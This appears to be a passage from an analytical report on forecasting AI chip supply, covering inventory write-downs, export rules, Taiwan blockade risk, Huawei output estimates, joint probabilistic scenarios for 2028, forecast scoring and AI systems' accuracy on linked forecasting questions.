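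| 2023 | $15.5 billion | $5.8 billion loss |
| 2025 | $37.4 billion | $8.5 billion profit |

Micron wrote down its inventory by $1.4 billion in a single quarter of fiscal 2023, and SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in calendar 2023. Memory makers responded by cutting investment, which left them with less capacity when AI demand rose. A production forecast made in early 2022 could have been right about the number of factories and still badly wrong about Micron's revenue.

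Memory makers are better protected now because customers have signed multi-year contracts. The next glut might therefore appear first in the accounts of Nvidia or a cloud company. Rising orders are a poor guide to demand during a shortage, but early signs of a glut would include shorter delivery times, falling chip rental prices, and inventories that grow faster than sales.

### How an export rule reached Nvidia's accounts

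A government decision can quickly turn inventory into a loss, as happened with Nvidia's H20 chip. On 9 April 2025, 18 days before Nvidia's quarter ended, the US government told the company it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. Accounting rules don't let a company value inventory at more than it expects to earn from selling it, and the H20 had few buyers outside China, so Nvidia had to write down what it held.

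Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold inventory and for parts it had promised to buy, according to Game Industry Library. Epoch AI attributes $1.9 billion of the charge to inventory, so most of the remaining $2.6 billion was probably for the promised parts. The charge reduced Nvidia's adjusted gross margin from 71.3 to 61.0 per cent.

The lost sales were larger than the charge. Nvidia said it could not deliver $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next. According to VectorShift, Nvidia recovered little of this after the government reversed its decision, because the large orders it had hoped for never came.

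A company's loss from a new rule depends partly on whether it can use the parts elsewhere. Nvidia could put spare memory into other products, but it could not turn a finished H20 into a faster chip. To estimate the cost of a future rule, a forecaster should therefore ask how many chips and parts are made only for the restricted market. Nvidia's total commitments are nearly eight times as large as in October 2025, but most of them are for products it can sell in many countries.

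### Do share prices reflect the risk of a Taiwan crisis?

A six-month blockade of Taiwan that deprived Nvidia of 2.7 million chips would reduce its revenue by about $180 billion, at $67,000 a chip. TSMC could lose half a year's revenue, or $88 billion. Investors know about this risk, but it is hard to tell how much it affects what they pay for shares.

In a simple valuation model, investors who want a return of r a year and expect profits to grow by g a year forever will pay 1 ÷ (r − g) times this year's profit. If each year also carries a probability p of a crisis that destroys a share L of the company's value, the multiple falls to 1 ÷ (r − g + p × L). The table assumes r is 9 per cent, g is 5 per cent and L is 60 per cent.

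| Yearly probability of a crisis | Price as a multiple of profit | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0 | – |
| 1% | 21.7 | 13% |
| 3% | 17.2 | 31% |
| 5% | 14.3 | 43% |

But a low multiple doesn't prove that investors have priced in a crisis. An investor who ignores the risk of a crisis but expects growth of 4.4 per cent would also pay 21.7 times profit. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody knows TSMC's long-term growth rate to within half a percentage point, and there is no identical company outside Taiwan to compare it with.

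Researchers could instead look at how share prices move when tension rises. If news increased the probability of a crisis by one percentage point and a crisis would reduce TSMC's value by 60 per cent, its shares should fall by 0.6 per cent. But they often move by about 2 per cent in a day for other reasons. A researcher would need around 44 days with such news to distinguish the effect from chance, and there have been few clear cases. In August 2022, when China held large exercises around Taiwan after a visit by the US politician Nancy Pelosi, the Taiwanese index fell by about 2 per cent and recovered within the week.

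Option prices offer another measure of the risk. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so one that pays only if TSMC loses half its value works like insurance against disaster. But a collapse in AI spending could also halve TSMC's share price, so the option's price doesn't isolate the risk of a disaster in Taiwan. Comparing TSMC's options with those of a chip company that depends on AI but less on Taiwan would help separate the two risks. Even then, few options last more than about two years, and buyers may doubt that anyone could pay them in a war.

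Some investors have acted on the risk. Berkshire Hathaway, then run by Warren Buffett, disclosed a $4.1 billion stake in TSMC in November 2022 and had sold all of it by the end of March 2023. Buffett said he was uneasy about the company's location. TSMC's New York shares had more than tripled by the end of 2025, so investors who ignored the risk did much better.

Share prices probably include a small discount for the risk to Taiwan, closer to the discount in the 1 per cent row than the one in the 5 per cent row. If the yearly risk rises to about 5 per cent from 2028, as suggested earlier, the shares are too expensive unless growth makes up for it. But the evidence for this is weak, and a forecaster should not use share prices to estimate the probability of a crisis.

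### Phone prices and official warnings

Consumers are already paying for the memory shortage. In early 2026 the research firm IDC expected the average price of a smartphone to rise by 14 per cent that year and shipments to fall by about 13 per cent. Consumers would then spend about the same in total on fewer phones. Gartner, another research firm, expected computer prices to rise by 17 per cent.

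Higher memory prices raise costs proportionally more for cheap phones, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. If memory is 20 per cent of the cost of a phone's parts, doubling its price raises that cost by 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a phone in which memory is a tenth. Manufacturers can also put less memory in each phone or stop making the cheapest models, so average prices don't reflect the whole effect.

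Official institutions worry more about what would happen if AI investment fell. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that AI companies' share prices looked stretched, and that lenders would share the losses if those prices fell because the companies were borrowing more to build data centres. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would reduce world growth that year by 0.4 percentage points, while faster adoption of AI could add up to 0.3 points.

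The IMF estimate came before most of the commitments described here. Nvidia's supply commitments alone have more than tripled since April 2026, so a similar fall in share prices might now do more damage. Such a fall would still cost far less than a year-long blockade of Taiwan, which Bloomberg Economics estimates would cut world GDP by 5.3 per cent.

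## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Forecasts of AI chip production have been roughly right for Nvidia and often far too low for Huawei. Packaging capacity has grown faster than analysts expected, and opening dates for new factories have moved both earlier and later. Chip companies rarely publish production counts, so most of the outcomes used to judge these forecasts are also estimates.

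### Huawei's output in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025. IDC counted 812,000 shipped in China, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

Forecasts made during the year ranged from a quarter of that number to almost exactly that number. TechPowerUp relays a Financial Times report on Huawei's plans, and TrendForce (2025) relays one from the Wall Street Journal. Wccftech's *Huawei will likely sell over 700000 units* gives an estimate by the bank Mizuho, and Epoch AI lists one by Bernstein. McGuire's December 2025 report for the Council on Foreign Relations cites the US Commerce Department's figure and adds two scenarios.

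| Forecast | Made in | Huawei chips in 2025 | Share of 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | February 2025 | 400,000 | 50% |
| Wall Street Journal | April 2025 | over 800,000 | at least 100% |
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 101% |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 50% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 100% |
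| Bernstein | Not dated | 700,000 | 88% |
| Mizuho | Not dated | over 700,000 | at least 88% |

Later forecasts were no more accurate than earlier ones. Huawei doesn't publish its output, so a forecaster in December had little more hard data than one in April.

The low forecasts were probably based on what SMIC could make. The Financial Times put SMIC's yield on Ascend dies at 40 per cent, and Mizuho put it at about 30 per cent. But Huawei also had a large stock of dies from TSMC, so its chip output depended less on SMIC's yield. According to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, CSIS reported in March 2025 that the stock held more than 2 million dies, enough for about 750,000 chips. A forecaster who added those dies to SMIC's output would have had good reason to expect well over 400,000 chips.

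Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may cover only chips made entirely in China, which would exclude any with TSMC dies or South Korean memory.

### The Council on Foreign Relations scenarios

McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company would make by each chip's total processing performance, then compared the totals. He took the chips' speeds mostly from roadmaps that Huawei and Nvidia published in 2025.

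The median case for Huawei follows the highest public estimates that McGuire accepted, and the aggressive case doubles them. For Nvidia, he assumed that output would grow by 50 per cent a year and that each new chip would make up 20 per cent of the company's output in its first year and 80 per cent in its second.

| | Median case | Aggressive case | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 0.4 million | 0.8 million | 0.8 million |
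| Nvidia chips, 2025 | 4.5 million | 4.5 million | 4.5 million |
| **Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, 2025** | **under 3%** | **5%** | **about 5%** |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| **Share, 2026** | **about 2%** | **4%** | **3.8%** |
| Huawei chips, 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | – |
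| Nvidia chips, 2027 | 10.1 million | 10.1 million | – |
| **Share, 2027** | **1%** | **2%** | **–** |

McGuire described 800,000 chips in 2025 as "double the highest public estimates", but the Wall Street Journal and Patel and colleagues had already published figures that high. He also said SemiAnalysis had forecast only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. The closest figure in Patel and colleagues' SemiAnalysis article is 250,000 to 300,000, but that is how many chips Chinese memory would allow in 2026, so he may have used a figure for the wrong year.

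His main conclusion, that Huawei makes only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, was much more accurate than his chip counts. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Nvidia's 4.5 million chips came to about 10 million H100e if 80 per cent of them were Blackwells, which makes Huawei's output roughly 5 per cent of Nvidia's. Figures for the last quarter of 2025 in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* imply 4.5 per cent.

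The median case's figures for the 2025 share and the number of chips were both about half the later estimates. But doubling a share of 2.5 per cent still leaves Huawei far behind. McGuire calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip output by 2027 would give it less than half of Nvidia's computing power. The other inputs were also easier to get right than Huawei's output, because Nvidia's chief executive had said how many chips the company would make in 2025 and both companies had published their chips' specifications.

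For 2026, two overestimates in the aggressive case cancelled out. Two million Huawei chips, half of them 910Cs and half Ascend 950s, would come to about 1.3 million H100e, nearly 50 per cent above Epoch AI's estimate. A 4 per cent share then implies about 32 million H100e for Nvidia, about 40 per cent too high. This was partly luck, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits both companies' production, so some errors in the two totals should tend to cancel.

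The 2027 figures already look less reliable. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only Ascend 950s that year, and that Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as fast as Huawei's by the second half of the year. Huawei has since brought forward its next chip, so the ratio now looks closer to nine. Company roadmaps seem to be a good guide to the next year's chips, but a weaker guide to those of the year after.

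### A substitute that forecasters ruled out

Patel and colleagues were almost exactly right about 2025 but too pessimistic about 2026. They expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and said it could not make 1 million chips in 2026 without getting more. They thought Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

Patel and colleagues forecast the supply of Chinese HBM fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 240,000 chips with it in 2026, though each has a quarter less memory than the chip they assumed. But they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models or large-scale use, and Huawei then designed the Ascend 950PR around what is probably slower memory. The 750,000 950PRs bring the total without foreign HBM to 990,000, which is still just under a million but more than three times what they expected.

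Bloomberg's figure for Huawei's planned 2026 output also looks too low. Bloomberg reported a maximum of 1.6 million dies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, that is 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch's estimate.

Some forecasts for Chinese companies may be too high. Cambricon's target for 2026 was 500,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Epoch AI. It shipped about 100,000 in the first half, so it would have to ship about four times as many in the second half to meet the target.

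### Packaging capacity at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's dataset includes industry forecasts of 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month for the end of 2026. In July, Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) reported that TSMC had originally planned 110,000 but would pass 130,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave the same figure of 130,000 in September. That figure is also a projection, but it is much more recent than the forecasts in Epoch AI's dataset and 30 per cent above the middle of their range.

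The error is smaller for the year as a whole. If capacity rises steadily to 130,000 wafers a month, as in the earlier example, TSMC can package only 18 per cent more wafers in 2026 than if it had risen steadily to 100,000. The extra capacity probably raised chip output by less than 18 per cent, because memory was scarcer.

TSMC can usually get new packaging tools within a year, so when demand is strong, a forecast made a year ahead is more likely to be too low than too high.

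### Opening dates in Arizona

TSMC's own forecasts for its first two Arizona factories have been wrong by about a year at most.

| Factory | Forecast made in | Forecast start of production | Actual start or latest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | May 2020 | 2024 | Late 2024 |
| First | July 2023 | 2025 | Late 2024 |
| Second | December 2022 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Second | April 2024 | 2028 | Third quarter of 2027 |

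TSMC delayed the first factory in 2023 because it could not find enough skilled workers, but still started production in the year it had first promised. The revised date for that factory turned out to be too late, and the revised date for the second now looks too late as well. A forecaster who hears about a delay should therefore move the expected opening date back, but not assume that more delays will follow.

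The size of TSMC's Arizona project was much harder to predict than its timing. The company's pledge is now 22 times what it was in 2020. Someone who in 2020 correctly forecast when the first factory would open could still have badly underestimated TSMC's American capacity in the 2030s.

### China's process technology

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC could start making 5 nm chips for Huawei that year. SMIC's next process, N+3, reached the market in a Huawei phone in late 2025, so the forecast was at least a year too early. Epoch AI classes N+3 as 7 nm, which would mean SMIC had still not reached 5 nm.

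McGuire wrote in December 2025 that SMIC was stuck at 7 nm. He was right by Epoch's classification, but SMIC's N+3 process fits about a quarter more transistors into a square millimetre than TSMC's first 7 nm process, which fits about 91 million. Forecasts of transistor density or good dies per wafer would be easier to check than forecasts of node names.

### How reliable the outcomes are

The two later estimates of Huawei's 2025 output agree closely, but Epoch AI relied largely on Patel and colleagues' forecast because it was the most detailed. Epoch's estimate is therefore weak evidence that the forecast was right.

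IDC's count is better evidence. It put Cambricon's total for 2025 at about 116,000 chips, and the company's annual report gives sales of 117,436 units. Epoch AI attributes about 7,200 of those units to small chips for other uses, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips, so IDC was about 5 per cent too high. But IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, almost half of the 4.5 million AI chips that Epoch thinks Nvidia sold worldwide, so IDC probably includes weaker cards that Epoch leaves out.

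Even estimates for earlier years differ widely. For 2024, the Financial Times put Huawei's output of its main chip, the 910B, at 200,000, while Patel and colleagues estimated 507,000 Ascend chips of all kinds, most of them 910Bs.

Amazon has disclosed one of the few firm figures against which forecasts can be checked. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips that year, based on the packaging capacity TSMC had set aside for them. Amazon later disclosed a total of 1.4 million for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI attributes about 300,000 of these to 2024, which leaves about 1.1 million for 2025, in line with the forecast. One of Epoch's models, based on the size of Amazon's data centres, gave a two-year total of 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. The central estimate was 36 per cent too high, but the interval contained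 Amazon's figure.

### How wide a range should be

Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for past chip sales mostly run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it. A range for future sales should usually be wider, unless it draws on better information, such as a company's own orders.

For forecasts of Huawei's output a year ahead, a range from half to twice the forecast seems reasonable. That range would have included 800,000 for every 2025 forecast in the first table except the Commerce Department's, though only barely for two of them. It would have been too narrow for Patel and colleagues' 2026 forecast, which left out an entire source of memory.

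Forecast errors grow with the length of the forecast. If a forecast can be wrong by a factor of two each year, the typical error after three years is a factor of 3.3 if the yearly errors are independent, or eight if they all go in the same direction. A factor of five is a reasonable compromise for a three-year forecast. It also matches the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's lead over Huawei in 2028, which is 100 times, or about 20 times at the low extreme.

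The table applies the same reasoning to other quantities. It gives rough 90 per cent ranges, which are based on a small number of forecasts and assume no crisis over Taiwan. The last column is less certain because no forecast of chip output discussed above extended three years ahead.

| Quantity | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chip output | Factor of 1.25 either way | Factor of 1.7 |
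| CoWoS capacity at year end | Factor of 1.35 | Factor of 2 |
| Huawei's chip output | Factor of 2 | Factor of 5 |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | Factor of 2 | Factor of 4 |
| Opening date of a factory under construction | 6 months either way | 12 to 18 months |

By this measure, the earlier estimate of about 1 million H100e for Huawei in 2027 should have a range of 0.5 million to 2 million. If the rumoured 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month is a forecast for the end of 2027, its range should be about 150,000 to 270,000. Eastmoney reports that optimists already expect 240,000 to 260,000 a month.

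## How can production, policy, conflict and markets be joined in one forecast?

A joint forecast gives a probability to each combination of events, such as a blockade of Taiwan together with a fall in AI investment, and estimates how each would affect chip production, security and revenue. The example here is for 2028 and uses illustrative inputs, though most are close to estimates given earlier.

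### Outcomes that can be checked

A complete forecast includes an exact outcome, a probability and a time period, as von Sydow explains. A scenario describes a plausible future without giving its probability. A joint forecast needs a scenario for each branch and a probability for each scenario.

| Outcome for 2028 | What counts | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power from the US-designed chain | AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and finished in 2028, in H100e | Epoch AI's median estimate on 30 June 2029 |
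| Computing power from China's chain | AI chips from Chinese designers finished in 2028, wherever their dies and memory came from | Same source and date |
| US share of fabrication | Logic wafers at 5 nm or below finished in US factories, divided by the world total for the year | Average of at least two research firms' estimates, or no result if fewer publish one |
| Nvidia's revenue | Total revenue in fiscal 2029, which ends in January 2029 | Nvidia's annual report |

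Small details in these rules can change the answer a lot. Epoch AI calculates H100e from "dense" 8-bit speed, which excludes a shortcut that skips zeros. Nvidia also advertises speeds that are twice as high because they include the shortcut. The word "finished" matters too. Nvidia may sell a chip in February 2029 that it finished in December 2028, so the rule should require Epoch AI's adjustment for inventory.

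A country's share of production can also rise because another country produces less. Suppose the United States makes 14 per cent of advanced wafers in 2028 and Taiwan makes 80 per cent. If a blockade stopped four-fifths of Taiwan's production for half the year, the US share would rise to about 20 per cent with no increase in American output. The forecast should therefore include the number of American wafers as well as the share.

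The events that define the branches need rules as well. These would do for the example:

- Blockade: China's armed forces stop most commercial ships from reaching Taiwan's main island for at least 30 days in a row.
- Slump: Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spend at least 10 per cent less on capital investment in 2028 than in 2027.
- Looser controls: at least 1 million H100e of licensed American chips reach mainland China during the year.

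The last rule counts deliveries because a change in US policy may lead to very few, as with the H200 in 2026.

Even carefully written questions sometimes fail. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*.

### How the risks depend on one another

Demand for AI funds new chip factories, but changes in demand affect capacity only after a delay. Most of the factories that will make chips in 2028 are already under construction, so a slump in demand that year would leave them partly idle rather than reduce their number.

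Policy reacts to how many chips are available. When chips are scarce, every chip sold to China is one that an American customer wanted, and the January 2026 export rule is meant to prevent such sales. In a slump, sales to China no longer take chips from American customers, and chip companies have a stronger reason to lobby for exports.

A blockade would affect everything at once. It would stop production, frighten investors and make chip exports to China politically impossible.

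Conditional probability describes these links. The probability of a slump given a blockade, written P(slump | blockade), is the chance of a slump in a year when a blockade happens. The chance of both is:

P(blockade and slump) = P(blockade) × P(slump | blockade)

Suppose a blockade has an 8 per cent chance, and a slump has a 24 per cent chance overall but a 70 per cent chance if there is a blockade. The chance of both is 8 per cent × 0.70, or 5.6 per cent. Multiplying the two separate forecasts would give 8 per cent × 0.24, or 1.9 per cent, about a third of the right answer.

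### A worked example for 2028

This example begins with production and conflict alone. Nvidia represents the whole US-designed chain and would make 100 million H100e in a normal year, close to Epoch AI's estimate. The chance of a blockade is 8 per cent, higher than the 5 per cent suggested earlier. A blockade would last from January to June and remove 80 per cent of output during that time, so Nvidia would make 10 million H100e in the first half of the year and 50 million in the second.

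Average output is 0.92 × 100 + 0.08 × 60, or 96.8 million H100e, but output in any one year of this example is either 100 million or 60 million. A company that planned for the average would be badly short of chips in a blockade.

The next step is to add a slump and a change in export controls:

- The chance of a slump is 20 per cent without a blockade and 70 per cent with one. A slump cuts orders by 30 per cent and prices by 20 per cent.
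- The chance of looser controls is 20 per cent if investment keeps growing, 40 per cent in a slump and zero in a blockade. Looser controls let China buy 5 million H100e, or about 2 million B300s.
- China makes 2.5 million H100e itself and gets another 1.5 million by smuggling or renting foreign chips. A blockade reduces the foreign supply to 0.5 million.
- Nvidia earns $9,000 per H100e, or $900 billion in a normal year. In a blockade, scarcity raises prices by 20 per cent, unless a slump cancels this out.

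The security measure is the new computing power left for the rest of the world, divided by what China gets. The financial measure is Nvidia's revenue.

| Branch | Probability | Nvidia's output (million H100e) | China gets (million H100e) | Rest of world ÷ China | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, controls unchanged | 58.9% | 100 | 4 | 25 | $900 billion |
| Growth, looser controls | 14.7% | 100 | 9 | 10 | $900 billion |
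| Slump, controls unchanged | 11.0% | 70 | 4 | 17 | $504 billion |
| Slump, looser controls | 7.4% | 75 | 9 | 8 | $540 billion |
| Blockade, no slump | 2.4% | 60 | 3 | 20 | $648 billion |
| Blockade and slump | 5.6% | 60 | 3 | 20 | $540 billion |
| **Average** | | **92** | **5** | **20** | **$804 billion** |

Losses from different causes don't simply multiply. A blockade leaves 60 per cent of normal output and a slump leaves 70 per cent of normal orders, but output in a year with both is 60 million H100e, not 42 million. Production is the lower of what factories can make and what customers want, and here customers still want 70 million. (If the blockade came in the second half of the year, output would be about 45 million, because Nvidia would have made only 35 million by June.)

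For the same reason, looser export controls raise chip output only in a slump. In a growing market, other customers would have bought the chips that go to China.

The links between events have little effect on the averages. If a blockade did not make a slump more likely, average revenue would be only about $4 billion higher, but the chance of a blockade and a slump in the same year would fall from 5.6 to 1.6 per cent. Multiplying the events' overall probabilities as if they were independent also understates the chance that none of them happens, giving 54 per cent instead of the 59 per cent in the table.

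A full version would also treat each branch's output as a range. A simulation could pick a branch at random, then a normal-year output from the range for 2028, and use the same draw for production, security and revenue.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The range for Nvidia's output is a factor of about 1.45 either way, and the range for China's is a factor of three. Both ranges are wider than the one-year ranges suggested earlier and narrower than the three-year ranges.

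| Assumption | Low and high values | Average output (million H100e) | Average ratio | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in a normal year | 70 and 145 million H100e | 64 and 133 | 14 and 29 | $563 billion and $1,164 billion |
| China's own output | 0.8 and 7.5 million H100e | 92 | 35 and 9 | $804 billion |
| Chance of a slump without a blockade | 10% and 40% | 94 and 86 | 21 and 19 | $839 billion and $733 billion |
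| Chance of looser controls in a growing market | 5% and 50% | 92 | 22 and 17 | $804 billion |
| Chance of a blockade | 3% and 15% | 93 and 89 | 20 | $816 billion and $786 billion |

Normal production matters most for revenue, although the range shown is too wide because a larger supply would probably lower prices. China's own output matters most for the security ratio and has no effect on Nvidia's revenue in this model. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study memory and 3 nm wafers when advising an investor, and CXMT's memory yields when advising a defence ministry.

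The chance of a blockade hardly changes the averages, but raising it from 3 to 15 per cent makes a year with only 60 million H100e five times as likely. Rare events are therefore better judged by the chance of a very bad outcome than by the average.

### What a defence planner and an investor should read

A planner in the US government should compare the first two rows and ignore their probabilities, because export controls are partly the government's own choice. Loosening them in a growing market cuts the ratio from 25 to 10. The planner should also prepare for a blockade, even though the yearly ratio of 20 looks harmless. During the six months of the blockade, Nvidia makes 10 million H100e and China gets 1.5 million, so the ratio is only about 6.5.

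An investor needs both the probabilities and the revenue column. Revenue has a 74 per cent chance of being $900 billion and a 26 per cent chance of being between $504 billion and $648 billion. Looser controls add $36 billion to revenue in a slump but nothing in a growing market. An investor can't avoid the risk of a blockade just by buying shares in AI companies that don't depend on Taiwan, because in this example 70 per cent of blockades coincide with a slump.

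The two readers can disagree about which year is bad. A slump with unchanged controls gives the lowest revenue in the table, but the rest of the world still adds 17 times as much computing power as China.

### Indicators and updating

A good indicator is one whose result is likely to change the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, measures this as the value of information, which depends on how likely an event is and how much it would change a forecaster's mind.

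Taiwan's election in January 2028 would move the earlier 5 per cent estimate for a blockade or invasion that year by about 2 percentage points, whoever wins. A report that China was gathering an invasion fleet might raise the estimate to 50 per cent. But if such a report has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a given month, checking for it that month would move the forecast by less than 1 point on average. Both are worth watching, but the election is more informative.

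| Date | Indicator | Source | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | TSMC's 2027 budget (analysts expect about $80 billion) | TSMC earnings call | Normal output in late 2028 and 2029 |
| 17 February 2027 | End of the grace period for data centres that serve Chinese companies | BIS | China's rented computing power |
| February 2027, then quarterly | Nvidia's supply commitments ($390 billion in October 2026) and inventory | Nvidia's accounts | Chance of a slump |
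| During 2027 | CXMT's HBM yields (20 to 30 per cent in October 2026) | Trade press and teardowns | China's own output |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Start of 3 nm production in Arizona | TSMC | US share of fabrication |
| January 2028 | ASML's EUV deliveries for 2027 (about 85 planned) | ASML's annual results | Normal output from 2028 |
| January 2028 | Taiwan's presidential election | Official results | Chance of a blockade |

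Forecasters can update the odds of an event by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if it isn't. Suppose a forecaster starts 2028 with a 20 per cent chance of a slump, or odds of 1:4. By April there has been no blockade, but the price of renting AI chips has fallen by a third since January. If that happens in 60 per cent of slump years and 10 per cent of other years, the ratio is six. The odds of a slump rise to 6:4, which is a 60 per cent chance.

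The rest of the forecast then has to change. The chance of looser controls rises from 24 to 32 per cent, because a slump makes them more likely. Average revenue for the year falls from $824 billion to $671 billion, and the average security ratio falls from 20 to 17.

Forecasters can easily double count related indicators. Falling rental prices, shorter delivery times and cancelled orders may all have the same cause. A forecaster who multiplied the odds of a slump by six for each indicator would put its probability at 98 per cent, which is far too confident.

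### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 8 per cent for a blockade scores 0.0064 if there is none and 0.85 if there is one.

This score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. If the true chance of a blockade is 8 per cent, a forecaster who says 1 per cent will on average score only 0.005 worse than one who says 8 per cent. Logarithmic scores penalise such overconfidence more heavily. Metaculus compares two forecasters by taking the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome and multiplying its natural logarithm by 100. The forecaster who said 8 per cent would lose 7 points in a year without a blockade and gain 208 in a year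 with one.

For quantities, forecasters can give percentiles and score each one separately. Suppose a forecaster puts the 90th percentile of Nvidia's output at 130 million H100e, meaning a 10 per cent chance that output will be higher. Under the pinball loss, a standard scoring rule, the penalty is 0.9 points for each million by which output exceeds that figure and 0.1 points for each million by which it falls short. A result of 160 million adds 27 penalty points, and a result of 100 million adds 3. The heavier penalty for results above the figure gives forecasters a reason to set the upper end high enough.

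Linked questions also need lower weights in scoring. A blockade of Taiwan would make forecasts of production, revenue and the US share wrong at the same time, so the bad scores would all reflect one mistake. Metaculus gives lower weights to some questions whose results are likely to move together.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score because only one of the conditions occurs. According to Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, a forecaster on the site answers a question twice, once assuming an event happens and once assuming it doesn't, and Metaculus scores only the answer whose condition is met. With an 8 per cent chance of a blockade each year, it could score a forecast of output during a blockade about once in 12 years.

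Policy forecasts are also hard to check because a government may act on them. If officials keep controls tight because a forecast says that loosening them would help China, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts that are right about the action taken from those that are also right about the actions not taken. A good record on actions taken does not prove skill at forecasting the alternatives.

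### Published attempts at joint forecasts

Some published work covers parts of the problem. Bloomberg Economics has published scenarios for a Taiwan crisis without probabilities, and Epoch AI's ranges for Nvidia's and Huawei's output don't account for a possible blockade. Von Sydow found no public study up to 2023 that weighed all the main factors likely to affect a Chinese decision to use force. Most covered military strength and political attitudes, with little on economic incentives.

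Forecasting platforms have the tools for a fuller attempt. Metaculus ran about 60 conditional questions in its *Conditional Cup*, which lasted 14 months and ended in December 2024. Its users can also forecast a quantity separately for each answer to a yes-or-no question, so they could forecast Nvidia's output with and without a blockade.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to choose forecasting questions in a 2022–2023 project. It asked 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) which events would change their minds about the risk of human extinction from AI. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting platforms. But only eight people rated the questions, and the method took a lot of work. The researchers suggest shorter interviews and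 fewer questions.

### How well AI systems handle linked questions

AI systems could make joint forecasts much faster to produce, because they can answer hundreds of conditional questions in an hour. They now forecast single events about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In the spring tournament on Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 1.25 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points.

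The comparison with superforecasters has critics. Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that their forecasts date from 2024 while the AI systems keep improving. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that when forecasters could see a market price, none of them, human or AI, had reliably beaten it.

AI models are weaker at forecasting linked questions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on simulated worlds, which the researchers could rerun 1,000 times to find the true probabilities. In a strategy game, the researchers told each model one true fact about the future and asked it to revise its forecast. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time, but often too far or not far enough. On average, the revised forecasts were no better than the original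 ones. A simple baseline that ignored the fact and used frequencies from other games beat every model.

The models also overestimated the chance of rare events in a city simulator, giving them average probabilities of 5 to 30 per cent when the true average was 1.5 per cent. In the strategy game, they set the upper end of long-range forecasts too low, and results exceeded their 75th percentile 56 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent. An AI forecast for 2028 might therefore exaggerate the chance of a blockade and underestimate how many chips could be made in a good year. Lee and colleagues mostly used the lowest reasoning settings, so the same models might do better at higher ones.

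AI forecasts of related events can also contradict one another. Suppose a model puts the chance of a blockade at 8 per cent, the chance of a blockade without a slump at 3 per cent and the chance of a blockade with a slump at 7 per cent. The last two should add up to 8 per cent, but they add up to 10. Someone trading bets that pay $1 at those odds could sell the two parts for 10 cents, buy the whole for 8 cents and make 2 cents whatever happened. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the guaranteed profit from 15 models' forecasts of share prices. The profit rose when questions linked two companies or several days, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold.

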